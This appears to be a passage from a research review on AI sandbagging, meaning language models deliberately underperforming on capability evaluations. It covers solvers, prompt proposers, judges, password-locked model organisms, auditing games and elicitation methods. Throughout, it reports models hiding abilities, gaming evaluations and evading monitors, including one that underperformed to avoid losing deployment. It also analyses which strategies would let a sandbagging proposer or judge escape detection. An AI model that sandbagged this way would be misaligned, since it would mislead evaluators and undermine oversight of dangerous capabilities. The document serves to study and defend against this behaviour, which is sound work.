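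A score below chance on a multiple-choice test can be another sign that a model is holding back. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this check from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect patients who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models in the study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave 58% of its answers to just two of the options, and raises the question of whether such a pattern could itself reveal sandbagging. A solver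 that scores at or above chance still passes the below-chance check.

A proposer can do less direct damage. If its prompts score 35, 38, 41 and 43, the loop drops the ones that do worse than the starting prompt and keeps the best. Scoring the prompts externally protects the evaluator from a harmful one, but the loop can only choose among prompts that have been written. If the proposer withholds a prompt that would have found 70 flaws, the results won't show that it's missing.

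Because the outside score would pick out a good prompt, a proposer that is holding back has to avoid writing even one. If it writes 20 prompts and each has a 5% chance of being good, the search has a 64% chance of finding a good one. Even at 1% per prompt, the chance is 18%. A sandbagging solver has more room for error, since a few extra correct answers barely change its score.

A task writer can leave out the tasks that would reveal a capability. In the example, it fills all 100 places with an easy type of flaw, and the solver finds 90 of them. The score is accurate and doesn't look suspicious, but it doesn't measure whether the solver can find difficult flaws. The evaluator may not notice this gap without an independent list of the abilities the test should cover.

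A judge can hide a good prompt even after the proposer has written it. If the best prompt produces 70 correct answers out of 100 but the judge marks 30 of them wrong, the prompt appears to score 40 and the search drops it. This is probably the easiest case to catch, as long as someone can recognise a correct answer. Half of the 60 failed answers are right, so an expert who rechecks five of them at random has less than a 3% chance of finding that all five are wrong.

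An outside check on one role does little about sandbagging in the others. A human expert can replace the proposer, but a sandbagging solver will still find about 40 flaws when given the expert's prompts. New tests from another source don't help if the model that grades them rejects the answers that reveal the capability.

### Whether separate sessions could keep this up

A long search uses hundreds of separate sessions, and a model hiding an ability would have to hide it in nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, a 2025 study of models told to underperform at research, makes this point about related tasks, where a model that holds back on one but not another risks being caught when someone compares the transcripts.

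Running many sessions is a strong safeguard only if the sessions decide independently. If each session has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that 20 independent sessions all do so is only about 1%. But copies of a model have the same weights, so they will often draw the same conclusion from the same warning signs, even without communicating. If one shared cue determines what they all do, the chance that all 20 hold back stays near 80%.

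Some indirect evidence suggests that copies act alike. Anthropic tested whether models could take a particular action in 1% of sessions when told to. Some managed it when the prompt supplied a random string or told them to make one up and base the decision on it. Without either kind of help, none took the action in 4,000 attempts. This suggests that copies of a model tend to make the same choice unless the prompt gives them a way to differ, though the experiment did not involve sandbagging.

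Copies of the model in different roles are harder to keep acting alike because they see different things. The solver sees one program to inspect, while the proposer sees a folder of records and scores, so one may recognise a dangerous-capability test when the other does not. If only the solver holds back, a cooperative proposer may serve as an extra monitor for the evaluator by reading the solver's reasoning and reporting that the solver is failing on purpose.

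A proposer can sandbag without the solver's cooperation. The solver can work honestly, find 40 flaws using the starting prompt and 43 using the proposer's mediocre one, and leave accurate records. The transcripts don't contradict each other because only the proposer's is misleading. Comparing transcripts from different roles therefore helps more against a sandbagging solver than against a sandbagging proposer.

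A copy might also notice the problem and ignore it. Anthropic tests for a related bias by having Claude grade transcripts of bad behaviour and telling it that either Claude or another company's model wrote them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports no significant favouritism. The *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Mythos 5.1, from September, reports a clear bias of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, which would rarely change a verdict. However, the test concerned leniency towards misconduct, and a model might respond differently to a copy that is hiding an ability.

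### Holding back on few tasks or on many

The essay from Redwood Research argues that a sandbagging model faces a dilemma. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, the failures stand out, because models usually do worse on harder problems and their scores often follow a trend from one generation to the next. If it underperforms on many tasks, training is more likely to remove the sandbagging. In the essay's example, a model that puts an unusual number of bugs into important safety research looks suspicious, while one that does all research badly leads many engineers to try to improve it.

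The first half of the dilemma works only if people know roughly how well the model should do. One exception in the essay is a model's ability to fool a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The essay's author has no idea how good models should be at this, so a poor result would not raise suspicion.

The gain from searching for a better prompt or harness is just as hard to predict. When Lbath and colleagues used the same optimizer on two solvers, one gained 27 points and the other 4. In Xu's experiment, one benchmark accounted for nearly all of the improvement on new tasks. Because gains vary this much even when the model isn't holding back, an evaluator who sees a gain of 3 points has little reason to think the proposer should have found 30.

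A developer can train the proposer, the model that writes the prompts, by using the solver's score as the reward. This would probably improve a proposer that wrote bad prompts for every task. But one that did so only for dangerous tasks would lose no reward unless the training included such tasks. The essay calls underperformance "concentrated" when it is unlikely to show up in training, and considers sandbagging a likely example.

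Training is also less reliable when no program can measure the result and a model has to grade the work. The 2025 Anthropic study tested whether graders would reward honest research over deliberately poor research. Each grader picked the best of five transcripts from a mix of both kinds. Monitoring models picked honest work about 1.5 to 3 times as often as random choice would. The preference model used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, which was trained to predict which answers people will like, also favoured honest work, but the one from the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Anthropic concluded that preference models penalise sandbagging only by coincidence.

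The dilemma is therefore a real obstacle for a solver when people have measured its skills many times, as in school mathematics, but a much weaker one for a proposer working on a new benchmark, because nobody knows what a good search would find.

### What models have done in tests

Experiments on sandbagging differ mainly in how much of the strategy they give the model. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which tests whether models resist training, sets out a scale for this. At one end, the prompt explains the whole strategy, including deliberate underperformance, and the model only has to carry it out. At the other, the prompt mentions only that the model is in training, so the model has to realise that its answers will affect how training changes it, think of underperforming, and do it.

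Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers told to underperform. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while still scoring well on harmless ones. This showed that models could sandbag selectively, but not that they would do so without being asked.

Later studies extended the result from answering questions to doing research. The 2025 Anthropic study used 16 machine-learning tasks, such as training a program to tell positive book reviews from negative ones, with a weaker model watching for sabotage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to see an example before it could underperform without looking suspicious, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next version, could do it without one. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet did have an example, its results fell to about the level of an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the monitor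 rated its work no more suspicious than usual. Anthropic thought a person would still have noticed. This is the closest evidence on whether a model could hold back as a proposer, since a proposer edits a harness, which is similar work.

In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave a model a reason to underperform without telling it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) appears to describe this experiment. The model's stated goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and it learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The model came up with this strategy itself, but the prompt supplied the goal and the threat to that goal.

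How strongly a model reacts to such a threat depends on the wording. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) had one model repeatedly rewrite a document warning another model of the consequences of a high score. The original, handwritten warning had almost no effect on the second model's arithmetic.

| Solver | No warning against high scores | Handwritten warning | Optimized warning |
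|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.8 | 97.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 93.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 | 99.7 | 26.5 |

*Accuracy in percent on 600 arithmetic questions per condition.*

An evaluator who tried only the handwritten warning would have concluded that these models don't sandbag. Testing willingness to sandbag has the same weakness as testing ability, because a few prompts can't show how strongly a model could react. The effect was smaller on harder tasks. On a set of science and engineering questions, GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 81.8% to 68.2%, and the model often wrote that it would choose a wrong answer and then gave the right one.

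It is less clear that the models were acting out of self-preservation. They may simply have done what the document seemed to call for. Chaudhary replaced the reasoning behind wrong answers with reasoning from the condition without the warning, and the models went back to the right answer in 99.3% of cases. This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but the replacement reasoning also contained the solution, so the answer would probably have improved whatever the models' original motive.

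The system cards report checks for sandbagging in ordinary dangerous-capability tests, where nobody has deliberately given the model a reason to sandbag. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had another Claude model read 2,440 transcripts covering AI research, biology and cybersecurity. A researcher reviewed the nine it flagged. In two, the model had decided not to try very hard at part of a harmful biology task. Both came from a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests so that refusals wouldn't hide its abilities. In six others, the same version considered refusing but went ahead.

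Anthropic did not regard this as a sign that the final model sandbags, and it could not tell whether the two answers were worse as a result. The stated motive was to avoid harm rather than restrictions, but a model that holds back with good intentions can still cause evaluators to miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought the behavior was unlikely to have significantly affected its conclusions, partly because the most important tests did not involve obviously harmful tasks.

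Anthropic examined 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and found no signs of sandbagging. If the grader caught every case, the sandbagging rate in similar transcripts would be below about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But a model that holds back without mentioning it may leave nothing for a grader to find. Estimates of how well models can hide their actions also depend on elicitation. Anthropic found that better prompts made Mythos 5 substantially better at completing a forbidden side task unnoticed when told to do so.

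Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than the company believes. It also treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a threat that needs its own argument.

Newer models react more to being tested, though it is unclear how this affects their scores. The November system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes behaviour. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding a single line about measuring behaviour cut the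 share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers only cheating in one artificial environment, but it shows that a recent model can behave very differently when told that someone is measuring it.

### How well a model knows its own abilities

To underperform deliberately without raising suspicion, a solver has to predict how well it would normally do. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured this ability by asking models, before they tried each Python programming task, to predict whether they would solve it. The study tested five models from each of the Llama, GPT and Claude families, with reasoning turned off so that the models couldn't solve the task while making the prediction.

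The models were overconfident, and this would make them overshoot when trying to look weak. Suppose a model believes it can solve a fraction b of the questions, can really solve a fraction a, and tries just often enough to reach a target score T by its own estimate. If all the questions are about equally hard, its expected score is

T × a / b.

A model that aims to score 50%, believes it can solve 95% of the questions and can really solve 60% would score about 32%. It fails some questions on purpose and others because it can't answer them.

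Barkan and colleagues used the models' own predictions to simulate what would happen if each model aimed for GPT-4.1's score, without having any of them sandbag. They set an alarm for scores below that of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested, and every model would have scored well below it. Claude Opus 4, for example, would have scored below both Llama Scout and GPT-4o mini. More capable models were generally no better at judging their own abilities, although newer Claude models came somewhat closer to a target score than older ones.

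The formula also shows that this protection disappears if a model can solve every question and knows it, because a and b are then both 1 and the model hits the target exactly. Barkan and colleagues note that van der Weij and colleagues had already found models fairly accurate in this situation. They therefore recommend that tests used for regulation include extremely difficult questions.

Agents may also be able to measure their performance instead of predicting it. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, a 2025 study of machine-learning engineering, found that agents could deliberately lower their performance to specified levels. On such tasks an agent can usually test its work before submitting it, which may explain why these agents did better than Barkan and colleagues' results would suggest.

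A proposer is in a similar position because the loop tells it how each prompt scored. It can tell whether its latest prompt is better or worse than the previous one without any special insight into the solver's abilities. Poor self-knowledge is therefore much less of an obstacle to a sandbagging proposer than to a sandbagging solver that answers each question once.

### Telling a proposer that holds back from one that gives up

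There appears to be no published test of whether a model deliberately writes weaker prompts for itself. Chaudhary's experiment and the honey-and-dolphins prompt from the GEPA study show that a model can write prompts that ruin a solver's score, but in both cases the researchers asked for such prompts. A direct test could adapt the two conditions in *Propensities Please*. The same model would search for prompts on two equally difficult sets of tasks, only one of which carries a warning, and an outside program would score both. A consistently smaller gain on the tasks with the warning would be evidence of holding back.

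Without such a comparison, a poor search is weak evidence about intent, because honest proposers often do badly too. In the June 2026 experiment with hidden judges, 13 of 15 agents (87%) told to keep improving gave up early, though they had no reason to hold back. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a proposer is sandbagging, and that a sandbagging proposer would always stop early. An early stop raises that chance only to 5.7%, because an honest proposer would also stop early 87% of the time. Ten early stops in a row would raise it to about 18%.

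The proposer's explanation doesn't settle the question either, because an honest model that has run out of ideas and a sandbagging one can both report that the score has plateaued.

The evaluator can learn more by trying again with a fresh session or a different model. If a fresh session of the same model finds a better prompt, the earlier session had probably just got stuck. If fresh sessions keep failing and a different model of similar skill succeeds, the original model either has a particular weakness or is holding back. In both cases, the evaluator can use the better prompt to improve the capability estimate without knowing why the earlier attempts failed. The reason still matters for deciding whether to trust the original model with other safety work.

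## Which methods recover an ability known to be hidden

When a search for a better prompt fails, the result is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the model could have scored. To avoid this problem, researchers train a model to hide an ability, then test whether an elicitation method recovers it. They call a model that was deliberately given a flaw a model organism. Most model organisms of sandbagging are password-locked, meaning they perform well only when the prompt contains a certain string.

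### The recovered share

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure success by the share of the hidden score that comes back:

R = (E − L) / (U − L).

L is the locked model's score, U is its score with the password, and E is its score after elicitation, without the password. If a model scores 20% locked and 60% with the password, and a method raises its locked score to 50%, then R = (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. R is 0 if the method doesn't change the locked score and 1 if it raises it to the password score.

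R can exceed 1, because training may teach the model something new as well as unlock the hidden ability. R is unreliable when the hidden gap is small. With a gap of 10 points, an error of 5 points in E changes R by 0.5. Evaluators can't calculate R for an ordinary model, since U is what they are trying to find. They can only use R to rank methods on model organisms, and the ranking is useful only if real sandbagging responds similarly to those methods.

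### Password-locked models

Most later experiments build on a design that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, when it didn't. They built similar locks for competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code and multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

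Prompting helped only when the prompt included a guess very close to the real password. Adding worked examples left the score unchanged.

Fine-tuning worked much better. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model little to learn from. The training also carried over between subjects. For instance, training on algebra alone recovered the hidden ability in the rest of mathematics. But training on a subject where the model wasn't hiding its ability was not very effective, so the examples have to include some tasks where it is.

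The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the weaker Llama 7B wrote the answers, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

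An evaluator who has no good answers to show the model, but can recognise one, can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues had a model attempt 640 problems, marked the answers with a program, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability at programming and at explaining bugs, but only when the locked model already got some answers right. A model that succeeds 1% of the time produces about six correct answers per round to learn from. One that succeeds once in a million attempts has only a 3% chance of producing any correct answers across all 32,000 attempts. Some trained models have resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, although *Exploration Hacking* found that fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered their abilities.

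### Locks that are harder to open

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested a more robust model organism, trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken models. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Prompting may have failed there because a program has to be correct over many lines, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

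A later comparison shows that fine-tuning is not always the most effective method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested several methods on two versions of Mistral, an open model. One was prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
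|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The study's own method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

*Accuracy in percent. The instruct version has had extra training to follow instructions. The last four rows are averages over five trials.*

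On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting beat both kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results were also erratic, with a spread of about 11 to 17 points around the average in five of the eight cases. No method in the table worked best on all four models.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt had no effect, while here they were among the best methods. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on both how well the model is locked and how good the method is, so both results can be right. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model hides its ability should therefore try several methods and keep the highest score.

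### A game with hidden sandbaggers

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by UK AISI with FAR.AI and Anthropic, removed that advantage. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks:

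- Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on most tasks unless it received a password.
- Oak, made from the same 70B model, hid only its skill at hacking challenges. Its "password" was the formatting of the tool descriptions. It underperformed with the usual four-space indentation and did better with two spaces.
- Baobab was honest, but the red team had trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat the answer options.
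- Maple was honest too, but it sometimes switched between languages while reasoning.
- Yew was simply Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked like a larger model.

The tasks were reasoning puzzles, coding problems, hacking challenges, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The blue team could compare each model with an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 when it was allowed to train them. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%, with understandable evidence.

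| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Honest | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Honest | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Honest | 95 | 95 |

*The blue team's probability, in percent, that each model was sandbagging. The study notes that the team probably exaggerated these numbers to meet the rules for winning.*

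Without training, the blue team got only Oak right. It reported that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Most of these mistakes came from prompting. The team put worked examples in the prompt and tried sixteen system prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model. It expected sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. But Cedar improved less than Yew and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and different honest models responded to different prompts. The team never found a reliable way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one. Prompting did help catch Oak, whose hacking score rose by 8 points.

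Reading the models' answers did not expose Cedar either, because its mistakes looked like those of a model that was actually weaker. The team had done better in a practice game, where the sandbagger had learned from explicit instructions to underperform and sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

Probes were more promising. The team trained these simple classifiers on the models' internal activity while the models spoke as an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and repeated options. The team noticed this but couldn't correct for it, so it gave the probes little weight and missed Cedar.

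### One worked example

The conclusion about Cedar changed when the blue team trained it. For each task where they tried this, the team fine-tuned Cedar repeatedly on one correct solution by a Claude Opus model. Cedar then scored higher on all of these tasks than it did with its password, which means R was above 1.

The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking example. It trained Oak on reasoning and coding examples instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and became less suspicious that Oak was sandbagging. When the team later trained Oak on a hacking example, its hacking score rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by 13, so R was about 2.7. The training had done more than remove the lock, so an evaluator who counted the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated how much Oak was sandbagging.

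Training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, nearly every model approached a perfect score after training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model only had to copy the moves in the example.

These false alarms matter much less for measuring capability than for catching a sandbagger. An honest model that improves after one example was under-elicited. The higher score is usually the better estimate of its ability, unless the example gave away the answer, as in tic-tac-toe. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation itself, which could have inflated the gains.

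Training models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise any model's score, and usually lowered it. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, but often with training examples much closer to the test questions.

### Why real sandbagging could be harder to undo

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags deliberately. A locked model has learned to underperform automatically and may be unaware that it is doing so. A model that sandbags deliberately might adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities, but it might also be easier to catch if it has to plan its strategy in reasoning that people can read.

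In a post about the 2024 results, Roger and Greenblatt give two other reasons for caution. The locked models had learned from examples of good answers, so fine-tuning may only have had to restore something they had practised. A scheming model might also influence what it learns from elicitation training, for instance by improving only on the training tasks. But more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so a future sandbagger could be easier to train.

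Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with a small model that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. When they built the lock in from the start of training instead of adding it later, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though the total was still small. This suggests that a more deeply embedded lock is harder to remove, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model actively resisted.

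### Noise and edits inside the model

Adding random noise to a model's weights is an appealing alternative because it needs no correct answers. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it might disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the ability. In earlier experiments, noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models.

After the auditing game ended, its researchers knew which models were sandbagging and tried adding noise to them. They divided the highest accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. At these ratios, a model that starts at 40% would rise to about 44% or 42%, respectively. Part of both rises probably comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Models that were only prompted to sandbag typically doubled their scores. Noise may therefore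 be better at disrupting an instruction than at removing a trained habit. The Mistral results in the earlier table also suggest this.

Tan and colleagues made a more precise change. They recorded the internal activity of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 40 questions, with each model answering honestly and then sandbagging. The difference between the average honest and sandbagging activity gives a direction. While the model was sandbagging, they set its activity along that direction to the honest value at one layer. This recovered at least 70% of the hidden score in 28 of 33 runs, with a median R of 0.96. The edit has to come after the last layer that adds the sandbagging signal and before the model settles on an answer. The edit failed on all 15 circuit-broken models, which change their whole internal state over many layers.

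*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used this kind of edit on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovered as much as fine-tuning did. On programming tasks, the edit worked for models that specialise in code but was unreliable on a general reasoning model, whose writing also became less fluent.

An evaluator would have trouble using these edits on a suspect model, because they require examples of the same model answering honestly. An evaluator who already had a prompt that made the model answer honestly could score the model with that prompt instead.

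Tan and colleagues also saved the internal traces that the password leaves behind and inserted them while the model answered without it. This recovered the hidden ability in full, even on circuit-broken models, as expected, since it is mathematically the same as putting the password in the prompt. But traces of wrong passwords worked just as well, including one with an unrelated word and number between the same vertical bars. A prompt search could evidently unlock some models by accident, without finding the exact password, though Greenblatt and colleagues' locks were much stricter.

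### Prompts written by the hiding model

None of these experiments seems to have asked the model to write prompts that would unlock its hidden ability. The closest was in the auditing game, where the blue team had each model generate the system prompts and user messages it expected to see. The team was trying to detect sandbagging rather than raise scores, but the outputs of the sandbaggers Cedar and Oak suggested it no more often than those of the honest models.

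The evidence on prompting therefore comes from prompts written by others, not from self-elicitation. Some locked solvers don't respond to those prompts, and there is no obvious reason why they would respond better to their own.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on Cedar and Oak, which are both publicly available. Cedar hides its ability on most tasks, so it would probably write prompts at the level of the 8B model it imitates. Oak hides only its hacking skill, so it might be a reasonably good proposer. If Oak were rewriting its own harness, it could unlock itself just by changing the indentation of the tool descriptions. But neither model has information about its lock, so neither would deliberately avoid the change that opens it. A success would therefore show that self-elicitation can undo an accidental or trained-in weakness, but not that it works on a model that deliberately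 hides its ability.

### Safeguards for self-elicitation

Because a model can hold back in any role, an evaluator who uses self-elicitation needs some checks that don't depend on the model. The experiments suggest adding a second proposer, checking the scores with a program, fine-tuning a copy of the model, and writing down an expected score in advance. The table uses the earlier example of 100 programs with security flaws and assumes an expected score of about 65, based on related models.

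| What is happening | Its own prompts | Another proposer's prompts | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is weak at the task | 42 | 43 | 47 |
| It writes poor prompts | 43 | 68 | 71 |
| It hides the ability as solver | 42 | 42 | 69 |
| It lacked the ability and training taught it | 42 | 43 | 69 |
| It hides the ability and resists training | 42 | 42 | 46 |

*Invented scores out of 100, checked by a program.*

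A second proposer reveals poor prompts, and fine-tuning reveals a solver that hides its ability. But a hidden ability can look the same as one that training just taught, and a model that resists training looks like a weak one. In all five cases, the score from the model's own prompts is more than 20 points below the expected score, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show which explanation is right.

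The second proposer can be a person or a different model. A model is usually cheaper: using Claude to improve Gemma's harness cost about $22 in fees, while METR's engineers spent weeks on each of two models. A second proposer can still fail, as in the auditing game, where a team of people had 160 hours and could not unlock Cedar with prompts. A different model may also miss the same prompts as the first, particularly if both come from the same developer, or it may itself hold back.

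A program can replace a biased or dishonest judge, but someone has to write it, and many important tasks, such as planning research, have no answer that a program can verify. It also can't stop a solver from giving wrong answers on purpose. The auditing game used tasks with clear right answers, and Cedar's low scores accurately reflected the answers it gave.

Fine-tuning a copy of the model has the best evidence behind it but needs the most preparation. The evaluator needs access to the weights or to a training service, along with good answers to the task being tested, since examples from other tasks would have missed Oak. Training can also take too long. The blue team's 80 hours were not enough to train every model on every task. The evaluator should also give an honest model of similar ability the same training, because its improvement shows roughly how much the examples teach. In the auditing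 game, a stronger model supplied the examples. The most capable model available has no stronger model to supply them, and a weaker model's answers may recover only part of the ability. The evaluator would then need expert-written answers or reinforcement learning, and a model that recognises training could still perform well during it and sandbag elsewhere.

Expected scores take little work to estimate if the evaluator already has results from earlier models in the same harness, but those models must be comparable to the new one. The blue team suspected Yew partly because it looked like a large model and performed like a small one. In tic-tac-toe, however, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 97%, better than some much larger models, so an honest large model could look like a sandbagger. The game's rules kept the team from working out which model each suspect came from. Comparing Cedar with the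 original Llama 3.3 70B would probably have exposed it. Developers can usually compare a new model with its predecessor, so checking against expected scores may be a stronger safeguard than the game suggests.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down the expected range and how large a shortfall would call for investigation. Otherwise, almost any score can seem suspicious. In the auditing game, an automated reviewer cited Baobab's 49.9% on the science questions as possible evidence of sandbagging because it was so close to half. An expected range based on earlier models will be too low if those models were also sandbagging, and a new model that hides just as much will fall within it.

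These safeguards are weakest for an ability that first appears in the model being tested. Earlier models provide no useful expected score, and there may be no good answers to train on. If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning is still an option, but only if the model succeeds at least occasionally.
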